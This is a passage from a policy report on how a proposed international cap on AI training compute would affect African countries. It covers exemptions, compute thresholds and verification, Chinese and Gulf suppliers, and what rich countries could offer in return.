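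Africans in these countries worry about AI less than Americans do, though more of them are worried than excited. Nigerians trust the United States and China far more than their own government to regulate AI, so a treaty council made up of those two powers might bother many Nigerians less than it would bother African ministers. This inference is tentative because many respondents knew little about AI. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who like a country generally trust it to regulate AI, so the answers may largely reflect what Nigerians think of America and China.

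A separate 2025 survey of more than 3,000 South Africans also found that many people had no firm opinion. According to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. Nearly 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, while 40% were neutral. Respondents' main fears were losing work to machines and being scammed.

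People who already use AI are more hopeful. Stuff, a South African technology site, reported on a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mostly in eight African and two South Asian countries. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, but depending on the country, 32% to 50% worried about its effect on their income. They overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules. Two-thirds used AI every day, so they were hardly typical of their countries. The most frequent users tended to be the most worried.

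In a 15-country poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), Nigerians were the most likely, on balance, to think AI would make society better. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists Nigeria and Egypt among six emerging economies where people are especially trusting of AI and more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. Abungu and colleagues would see that trust as a weakness, because it makes people easier to manipulate. It also means that a Nigerian politician would win few votes by slowing AI down.

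### Harms that neither access nor a cap would fix

Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa who is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, thinks the debate about powerful models leaves out most of what is going wrong. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether anyone can challenge the result.

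Her examples of deployment risks are everyday ones. A lender's scoring system turns down market traders because they have no formal records, and a welfare system stops someone's payments without offering a way to appeal. She also cites a United Nations scientific panel's report that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could make that mistake in a clinic even if it had passed every test for dangerous abilities.

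A training cap would not help with any of this, because credit-scoring models take far too little compute to train to reach any proposed limit. Unlimited access to American chips would not give a trader the right to appeal either. According to Orembo, it would help to have working courts, tests in African languages, and a regulator with staff and legal powers. She suggests a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few member states could afford their own. In Cape Town, the Global Center on AI Governance and the city's university are setting up something similar, an African hub on AI safety. *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion based on the weakness of institutions in Kenya and Ethiopia. It calls global rules critical but insufficient and recommends national bodies to oversee AI.

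Abungu and colleagues warn poorer countries that worrying about AI in general is not enough and that someone must work specifically on the most capable systems. Orembo accepts that the risks from these frontier models are legitimate concerns, but she thinks the models already get most of the attention. Her article gives examples of harm but doesn't estimate how many people suffer it, so it cannot show that deployment risks are larger than the risk of catastrophe.

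Her case is strongest on what an African regulator should do first. A small office in Nairobi can force a lender to explain why it refused a loan, but it can't inspect a training run in Texas. Kenya's diplomats can still argue for limits on such runs without taking much from the regulator's budget. The two kinds of work would compete if foreign donors paid only for work on frontier models, or if a government treated a treaty on superintelligence as a substitute for a data protection law.

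### What a halt would cost in health, farming and schooling

The main objection to a training cap is that Africans would lose the benefits of better models. How much they would lose depends on which benefits need stronger models rather than just wider use of existing ones.

Some of the best evidence on existing models comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients without a doctor present. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* describes a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the tool's model. Across nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

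A randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics then tested whether patients did better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool found that its users wrote fuller notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, concluded that the tool was safe and improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

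Better decisions may still help patients in ways the trial could not detect. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only around 100 treatment failures, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Treating the defect could benefit that child for decades.

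The tool in the trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Under the draft treaty, the clinics could still use GPT-4o for as long as OpenAI offered it, or switch to an open-weight model of similar ability. Extending the tool to more clinics depends mainly on computers, internet connections and electronic records.

Much the same is true of farming and schools. A small model can already recognise some crop diseases from a photograph. In every African country in the youth survey except Nigeria, more than half the respondents said the cost of mobile data limited their use of AI, and a stronger model would not make data cheaper. Some respondents complained that AI tools were poor at Shona and Luganda. Larger models may be better at such languages, but smaller models trained on more Shona and Luganda text may be better too.

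Other gains probably do need stronger models. Such models might find new drugs for malaria or tuberculosis, or diagnose patients safely where there is no clinician to check the answer. Africans would benefit more than most, because they have more of these diseases and fewer doctors. These gains and the six harms are all forecasts, so anyone who dismisses the harms as speculative should dismiss the gains too.

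As a rough calculation, suppose a halt lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of Nigeria's 230 million people by one percentage point. That would save 230,000 Nigerian lives on average. Malaria kills nearly 200,000 Nigerians a year, so if the halt also delayed the end of malaria by about 14 months, the extra deaths would cancel out the lives saved. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the same one-point reduction would save as many Nigerians as malaria kills in about 12 years. Scher and colleagues consider extinction likely without a halt, so they would put the reduction much higher than one point, but they also expect that the halt could last for decades.

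## Whether poorer countries could safely be exempted

African leaders asked for an exemption from the limits on gas finance partly because their countries emit so little. Tripling electricity use in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, using only gas, would add only about half a percent to world emissions. Poorer countries also hold a tiny share of the world's AI chips, but whether exempting them from limits on compute would be equally harmless depends on which AI risks the limits address.

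### Harm that adds up and harm from a single failure

If every country agrees to cut emissions except one that emits 1% of the total, the others can make up for it by cutting slightly more. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* uses the term "summation" goods for benefits that depend on everyone's combined actions, with greenhouse gases as an example. It contrasts them with "weakest-link" goods, which need every country to take part. Its example is biological weapons research, where one country's programme could endanger everyone.

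Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is a weakest-link danger. They point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. They think a treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it, because a single system could destroy humanity.

Suppose, for example, that ten exempt countries each had an independent 1% chance of producing such a system within a decade. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. Other countries could not lower that figure by tightening their own limits, whereas they could offset exempt countries' emissions by cutting more of their own.

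The danger from an exemption varies by country. A country with few chips and an unreliable grid adds almost nothing to it. The danger depends on how many chips the country has, not on its share of the world total. If companies elsewhere doubled the world's stock of chips, an exempt country's share would halve, but its data centres could still train the same models.

An exemption would also matter more under a worldwide cap than it does under the American export controls. Today, a company with a few thousand chips is far behind the leaders, so anything it trains is weaker than models that already exist. If a treaty stopped the leaders, the same company could eventually overtake them just by continuing to train models.

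*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether governments should treat AI safety like a stable climate, as something that benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. It says safety requirements should not "unduly constrain" the use of AI against poverty. The comparison with climate explains why countries may leave the effort to others. It is less useful for judging exemptions, because it groups a stable climate, which depends on countries' combined efforts (a summation good), with AI safety, which may depend on the weakest effort (a weakest-link good).

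### Which AI risks have which form

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An "accumulative" one builds up from many smaller harms, including false information, manipulation, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which weaken institutions until a further shock makes them collapse.

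The smaller harms mostly grow with use, as warming does with emissions, and many of the victims of a country's surveillance or biased lending would be its own citizens. An exemption from limits aimed at these harms would therefore be much like an exemption for gas. The harm isn't exactly proportional to use, since Kasirzadeh argues that a fairly small shock could cause a weakened society to collapse, but one small country's contribution would still raise that risk only slightly.

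A takeover by a superintelligent system would be a single-failure risk. So would a model that could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, since one model and one group would be enough, regardless of where the model was trained. Cyberattacks are partly a single-failure risk. Ordinary fraud and ransomware increase with the number of attackers, but one exceptionally capable model might enable an attacker to disable a power grid.

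The case for exempting poorer countries is strong if a limit on computing power is meant to reduce everyday misuse, but much weaker if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that one model could cause.

### How much training a given number of chips allows

Governments often set limits in chips, while treaty proposals usually set them in FLOP. A simple formula connects the two:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

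Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 40% utilisation is typical of large training runs, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The Diffusion Rule's limits were 1,700 H100-equivalents for an order without a licence and about 50,000 for most countries. Over 90 days:

- 1,700 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
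- 50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The smaller total is slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that EU law already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, but may still train the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed worldwide bans, with thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The two with the highest thresholds, in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would also require a licence or similar approval from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

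| Limit | FLOP | 1,700 chips for 90 days | 50,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> | 500 times the limit | 16,000 times |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 times | 160 times |
| Extra duties, European Union | 10<sup>25</sup> | Half | 16 times |
| Ceiling, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | Half | 16 times |
| Ban, the two highest proposals | 10<sup>27</sup> | One two-hundredth | One-sixth |

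An order small enough to escape the American rule could thus have produced a model five times over the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The same model would have been too small to trigger the EU's extra duties. A government that promised poorer countries an exemption for "small" amounts of compute would need to say which of these limits it meant.

Limiting the number of chips doesn't cap the size of a training run, because a developer can run them for longer. A developer with 1,700 H100s would pass the EU threshold after 170 days. Scher and colleagues took this into account when they set their limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents. Assuming faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation, they calculate that 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>, which is longer than most people would wait.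 On the same assumptions, 1,700 chips would reach the banned level in a week.

### Why a safe exemption may shrink

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by looking for newer models that match an older one's abilities but took less compute to train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

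The next table shows how these rates would affect an exemption. It gives the number of H100-equivalents that could train a dangerous model in 90 days, assuming that such a model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. Nobody knows the true figure, so the table uses the highest threshold among the proposed bans.

| | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
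| Today | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| After one year | 107,000 | 5,400 |
| After two years | 36,000 | 90 |
| After three years | 12,000 | 1 or 2 |

At the slower rate, an allowance of 50,000 chips would stop being safe after about 20 months, and one of 1,700 after nearly five years. At the faster rate, these periods would be about five and 15 months. The range is so wide that a government could not responsibly promise a fixed allowance for a decade.

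A country would lose the gas exemption that Daggash and Ibrahim proposed only as its people came to use more electricity. It could lose a compute exemption, however, because researchers in California or Beijing had found a better training method, even if its own people were as poor as before.

Limiting chips would not necessarily stop researchers from finding such methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would slow this progress dramatically, and suggests combining caps with legal restrictions. An exemption for research is therefore riskier than it looks. If a laboratory in an exempt country published a more efficient method, developers everywhere could use it, and the amount of compute each could safely be allowed would shrink.

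Owners of separate data centres might also pool their chips. Ten owners with 1,700 H100s each would have 17,000 between them, enough for about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days if the chips worked together without losing speed. Slow connections would reduce that amount of computation, but researchers are getting better at training across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

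Foreign companies could use an exempt country's chips. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge expects governments to worry about a "compute haven", which would attract developers avoiding rules at home as a tax haven attracts money. Chinese companies have already rented chips abroad that they could not import. An exemption meant for Kenyan universities and businesses could benefit any company that rented data-centre space in Nairobi.

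A government could limit the exemption to local users and have cloud companies check who owns each customer and what it wants the compute for. Ansari thinks such checks are straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate across several. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and instead giving them access to large, easily monitored data centres over the internet. That would be safer, but it would leave African users with the "temporary permission" that Toluwani Akinniyi complained of after the American government suspended Fable 5.

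### Leaving small amounts of compute outside the rules

A limit need not cover small users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, to check how each country regulates frontier models. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Small-scale compute, and compute for other purposes, "should mostly be excluded". Belfield reports that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

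This approach has a practical advantage over a list of exempt countries, because a university in Kampala and one in Boston could both use the same small amount of compute without special permission. Exceptions that require permission can be of little use, as when Kosovo waited twelve years for the World Bank to decide on a coal plant. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology and other safe uses, but officials would have to authorise them, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

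Still, Belfield doesn't say how many chips count as small-scale. A country that wanted more would have to build a regulator good enough to satisfy the agency, which Germany could do more easily than Malawi. He accepts that critics could accuse the agreement of unfairly letting only some countries have a dangerous technology, as they have accused the nuclear treaty.

The proposal also assumes that frontier training will keep needing vast amounts of compute. Belfield thought that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 1,300 times what 50,000 H100s could do in 90 days. If the only dangerous models were those trained with that much compute, a country could keep 50,000 chips for years without causing alarm. He acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across several sites, would make his scheme much less useful.

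He expects the threshold for regulation to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier models. Barnett argues that it would have to fall. The disagreement is about what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is more capable than existing defences can handle, the threshold can rise as the frontier and those defences advance, which would be much better for a country hoping for a lasting exemption. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pandemic virus, the threshold has to fall as training a model with that ability takes less computing power.

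### Running a model and training one

Since no African laboratory trains frontier models, an exemption for running models but not training them could still be generous. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of a model's parameters. At 10% of their rated speed, 1,700 H100s could generate about 100 billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is roughly 1,900 tokens, or 1,400 English words, a day for every person in Kenya. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow such use in monitored data centres.

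Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the chips were only running models. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the cloud customers in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who were. Even without cheating, 95% accuracy would mean about 500 mistakes per 10,000 jobs, too many to accuse a government of breaking a treaty each time.

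Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a group of chips running a language model needs to pass little more than text in and out. Engineers could put 128 chips in a group, with fast connections inside it and only a slow one to the outside. Each group could run models for the public but contribute little to a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't have to read anyone's code, which might make the arrangement easier for a government to accept. Belfield suggests that chips restricted this way could go to countries that would not be allowed ordinary ones.

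The restriction works better for high limits than for low ones. A group of 128 H100s would need more than 20 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, but it could reach their ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months. A treaty that strict would need smaller groups or additional checks.

Inspectors and cameras could start work almost immediately, but Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of development. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch chips off wherever inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing. Even if nobody had broken a rule, a hospital network might lose its AI tools because verification technology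 was not ready.

Countries with very few data centres are easier to inspect, since a small team could visit every site. Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as smaller amounts of compute become dangerous, the search for small hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. That is as much a problem in rich countries as in poor ones, and rich countries have far more chips to hide.

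Separating use from training also stops being enough once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Its parameters might take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that they have deleted every copy. A model able to do AI research could also help its users build a more dangerous successor. Governments would then have to monitor use as well, which would put at risk the exemption that helped poorer countries most. Those countries therefore have a practical reason to want the largest developers stopped before they train such a model.

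### What would settle the question

The size of a safe exemption depends first on the smallest amount of compute that can produce a dangerous model. So little is known about this amount that the limits in proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-R1 has been freely available since January 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was probably safe with the methods of that time. That is weak evidence about what the same amount of compute could produce with the methods of 2028. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the dangerous level until a developer has passed it, and recommends acting early. Poorer countries would then get a smaller exemption from the start, because of a danger that might turn out to be remote.

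Better measurements of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling would show how long an exemption could last. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of ability tests and revising the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best score with less compute. A poorer country could ask for a published schedule of threshold reviews, so that a data centre it was planning did not become illegal without warning.

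Governments could more easily find out whether inspectors can tell training AI models from running them. They could pay one team of engineers to disguise training as ordinary use in a real data centre and another team to detect it. If the second team usually succeeded, poorer countries could have large amounts of compute for running models at little risk. If it usually failed, no country could safely have more than a small number of unmonitored chips.

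## Whether poorer countries would accept a deal or turn to other suppliers

If governments cannot safely exempt poorer countries from a limit on compute, they will have to persuade those countries to accept it. How much they need to offer depends on what those countries can get elsewhere. By late 2026 anyone could download a strong Chinese model, but Chinese chips were hard to buy. Gulf investors had money for African data centres but relied largely on American chips.

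### Chinese models and chips

Open-weight models are the best alternative Africans have. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (Rong, 2026), reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the world's ten most capable and that its licence lets anyone use and modify it. *An Open Door*, a 2025 paper from the American think tank CSIS, put open models about 15 months behind closed ones. That delay matters little to someone translating a form, but it could matter a lot to a bank whose attackers have the newest models. Early in 2026, Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions.

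A university that wants to run such a model itself still needs chips. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 20 chips, which means three ordinary eight-chip servers. The treaty Scher and colleagues drafted would allow only 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored data centre. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would fit on two servers, which hold exactly 16 chips.

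Most people will use Chinese models over the internet instead. TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) reports that China has opened a $150 million computing cluster in Shantou for "token export", in which servers in China answer requests from foreign users. No chips have to leave the country. But the Chinese government could cut those users off, much as the American government cut off users of Fable 5 in June 2026.

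Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In August 2026 it bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, with 1,408 of its best chips for training models and 600 more for running them. Stan estimates that the whole order would match a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If each of those did the work of two or three H100s, Egypt would get around 1,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 1,700 that the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer order without a licence.

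Huawei cannot easily supply more chips, because American restrictions on chipmaking machines limit its production. Chinese developers also want better chips, and they trained only two of the 22 Chinese models that CSIS counted in 2025 on Chinese ones. In November 2026 Huawei published a white paper on how to design AI data centres in Africa, but this does not increase the supply of chips. ITWeb's *Huawei unveils a blueprint for sustainable AI data centres in Africa* (2026) describes the white paper in the company's own words.

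Egypt did gain something from Huawei's bid, because the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt had announced no decision by early September (Thompson, 2026). On 8 September three companies, including Cassava, agreed in Cairo to build a separate $1 billion data centre with Nvidia chips (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Its initial 20 megawatts could run more than 10,000 H100s, at least ten times what Huawei offered.

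The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judges that neither Egypt nor China wants an exclusive relationship. Egypt can bargain without committing to one partner because it is a large market and a regional power. Malawi probably could not get two superpowers to compete over its data centres.

Buying from Huawei also carries a legal risk. American guidance presumes that using certain Chinese chips can breach US export rules, according to Serrari Group, a financial company. The guidance lists the 910B, an older chip that Huawei might use for part of the Egyptian order, but not the newer 950 series. American suppliers could be reluctant to deal with a company that buys a listed chip.

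### Data centres paid for by Gulf states

The largest Gulf-backed project in Kenya has stalled. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, costing more than $1 billion. It ran into trouble over power supply and government policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In August 2026 Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reported that a flagship Kenyan project, evidently this one, had been suspended, and attributed this to African grids having too little capacity for such plans. The next month Microsoft put a government-relations specialist in charge of East Africa, according to Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026).

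The United Arab Emirates has also announced $1 billion for AI in Africa, which Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, describes as a fund for African start-ups. Gulf money can replace American money, but it does not free Africans from American export controls. G42 needs the US government's permission to import advanced Nvidia chips, and the government could attach conditions to chips that G42 installs in Kenya.

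### Whether American limits push countries towards China

Critics of the Diffusion Rule feared it would push undecided countries towards China. CSIS makes the same argument about export controls in general, and adds that Western AI is expensive. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race* (2025) argued that the US government and American companies were trying to make other countries choose between the US and China. IT-Online, a South African site, suggests Chinese AI could become the "path of least resistance" for African governments that already depend on Chinese loans and construction.

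The argument is more convincing for models than for chips. Africans were already adopting Chinese models because they were cheap or free, and restrictions on American models would give them another reason. But Huawei had too few chips in 2025 to serve many of the customers that the Diffusion Rule would have excluded. Similarly, Chinese lenders did not generally replace the Western lenders that stopped financing gas.

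In August 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would not align with either the US or China on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI*). South Africa is a founding member of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, but Malatsi says membership carries no binding commitments. TechCentral reports that about ten of the organisation's 29 founders are African.

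South Africans deal with both American and Chinese suppliers. Cassava's "AI factory" in South Africa uses Nvidia chips, and the country's science ministry signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025. The minister, Blade Nzimande, met Huawei again in July 2026, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026).

This neutrality has had few drawbacks so far, but the US government wants to make it harder to maintain. A leaked draft letter warned the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI against also joining the Chinese-led organisation. South Africa was not among them, and Malatsi indicated that nobody had asked it to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain declaration. According to TechCentral, outsiders risk missing the investment and chip allocations that follow from such agreements. South Africa has some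 bargaining power, since it mines about 70% of the world's platinum and 38% of its manganese.

### China's own export controls

Chinese supply may come with conditions too. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover restricted models that companies install abroad, but not models that people use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

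Rong gives three tests for a restricted model, any one of which is enough:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The first figure is the one the US government used in the Diffusion Rule, which also exempted published models. A hospital in Lusaka could therefore keep running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But if it wanted a private copy of ERNIE 5.0, a closed Chinese model with more than 2 trillion parameters, the developer would probably need a licence from the Chinese government.

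Future models are the larger worry. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests some future releases may need permission. The public comment period closed on 15 November. The rules are not yet final, but companies already have to register certain transfers.

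Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, lists 12 additions in the same draft on making solar cells and their materials. China would ban exports of the technology for perovskite cells, a promising new type. African countries could still buy finished panels, but any that hoped to manufacture the newest ones would find it harder to get the know-how.

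Poorer countries can play suppliers against each other only while the suppliers compete. If the United States and China agreed to a worldwide cap on training, an African government could not avoid it by buying from the other country. Poorer countries would then have less bargaining power than under the American export controls, and would depend more on what the two powers chose to offer. Such a treaty is a long way off, though AsiaOne reports that the two countries opened a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026.

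### What rich countries could offer

In a 2025 report, Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, described three kinds of things rich countries could share: the resources that go into AI, such as compute; access to finished models; and the money made from AI. Sharing compute gives the recipient the most independence, but it also does the most to spread the ability to train dangerous models.

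India's government has already arranged for the country's researchers and companies to use more than 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Renting 10,000 H100s for African universities and start-ups at the usual commercial price of $2.50 an hour per chip would cost about $220 million a year. A donor could pay for that out of an ordinary aid budget, and the chips could be in data centres that inspectors already monitored.

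Scher and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the use of AI models to countries that join their treaty. This need not be expensive. Renting 1,700 H100 chips, which could supply every Kenyan with about 1,400 words a day, would cost $37 million a year, or less than a dollar per person. Doing the same for all of Africa would cost around $1 billion a year.

A guarantee of uninterrupted service is harder to provide. When the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic could not have kept such a promise to an African hospital. A useful guarantee would therefore have to bind the supplier's government too, for example by allowing it to suspend a model only for a stated danger and with notice to other members. Keeping an approved older model available as a fallback would also help.

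The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund to help poorer countries with compute, data and skills, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. According to CSIS, it was meant to create 500,000 jobs a year and lift 11 million people out of poverty by 2030. The $60 billion was a joint target for governments, companies and philanthropists, and the announcement did not bind any of them to pay.

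Munga lists several other promises, including a €58 million British fund for AI in the Global South. China's $50 billion pledge to Africa in 2024 also included some AI-related projects, such as a digital technology centre. None of this investment and aid is compensation for accepting limits on computing power.

The European Union auctions permits to emit carbon, which suggests that governments could raise money by auctioning permits for large training runs. Auctions would raise nothing under a treaty that banned all large runs, because there would be no permits to sell. Charging companies for the chips they own would be more reliable. The world has more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so an annual charge of $200 each would raise $3 billion, the UN fund's whole target. The $200 charge is less than 1% of the price of an H100.

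But governments might keep the money. The EU's carbon auctions raised almost €39 billion in 2024, most of which went to member states' own budgets. A treaty would have to send the revenue directly to the fund, so that donors did not have to approve it each year.

Development banks already finance data centres. In 2025 the World Bank's private-sector arm announced a $100 million loan to Raxio, which builds them in Africa. Offering cheaper loans to companies that install chips inspectors can verify, with built-in counters or restricted connections, would be a small step. Donors could pay the extra cost of these chips, as the World Bank's 2010 coal rules envisaged for cleaner power plants. This too is an inference, and the chips are not ready. A bank that refused to finance ordinary chips before verifiable ones existed would be doing what lenders did when they refused to finance gas without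 providing enough money for solar.

### What happened to the climate promises

African governments have good reason to be suspicious of such offers. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. The text tied the money to "meaningful mitigation actions" and openness about them, so the promise was part of a bargain.

Rich countries reached the sum two years late. The OECD, which keeps the official count, put the 2022 total at $115.9 billion. Loans made up 69% of the public money and grants 28%. A loan at market rates may still be useful, but counting it in full exaggerates what the rich country gave, because the borrower has to repay it. Oxfam, an aid charity, estimated the real value of the 2022 finance at $28 billion to $35 billion.

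Little of the private investment in clean energy reached Africa either. In 2025 the International Energy Agency put the continent's share of clean-energy investment at 2%, no better than the share of renewables investment that African leaders had complained about in the Nairobi Declaration two years earlier.

A closer precedent for an AI bargain is the partnership South Africa made at Glasgow in November 2021. Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the European Union promised $8.5 billion over three to five years to help South Africa move away from coal. A year later, the South African government published an investment plan in which it estimated that the country needed about $98 billion over five years. Only about 4% of the $8.5 billion was grants, and the rest was loans and guarantees.

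Eskom shut its Komati coal station in October 2022, and the World Bank approved $497 million, nearly all of it loans, to build solar panels and batteries there and retrain workers. People nearby complained that the old jobs disappeared before new ones arrived. South Africa was then suffering its worst power cuts, and Eskom later put off closing three other old coal stations until 2030. The United States left the partnership funding South Africa's move away from coal in March 2025, cutting total pledges from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion.

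Neither side fully delivered. South Africa got much less grant money than it wanted and lost a major partner after an American election. The donors got slower coal closures than they had expected. Closing a coal plant early during blackouts would have been a poor decision, but the delay shows why a donor might hesitate to pay everything in advance.

### What would make an offer credible

An African government would have more reason to trust an AI deal if it received something before it accepted limits, if rich countries accepted the same limits, and if it had a vote on later changes. Receiving something first would protect it from broken promises. Equal limits would address Osinbajo's complaint of double standards. A vote would matter because the safe amount of compute may shrink, so a government that accepts today's threshold may face a much lower one in five years.

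Payment in stages could satisfy both sides. A fund might install chips in a monitored data centre in Accra, for example, and pay each year's electricity bill after inspectors confirmed that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Ghana would keep the chips if the donors stopped paying, and the donors would lose one year's payment instead of the whole sum if Ghana shut out the inspectors.

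The table compares the main proposals. The judgments are inferences from their terms.

| Proposal | Benefit before restraint | Same limits on rich countries | Vote for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Not guaranteed | Yes, but leading companies keep the models they have | No, at first |
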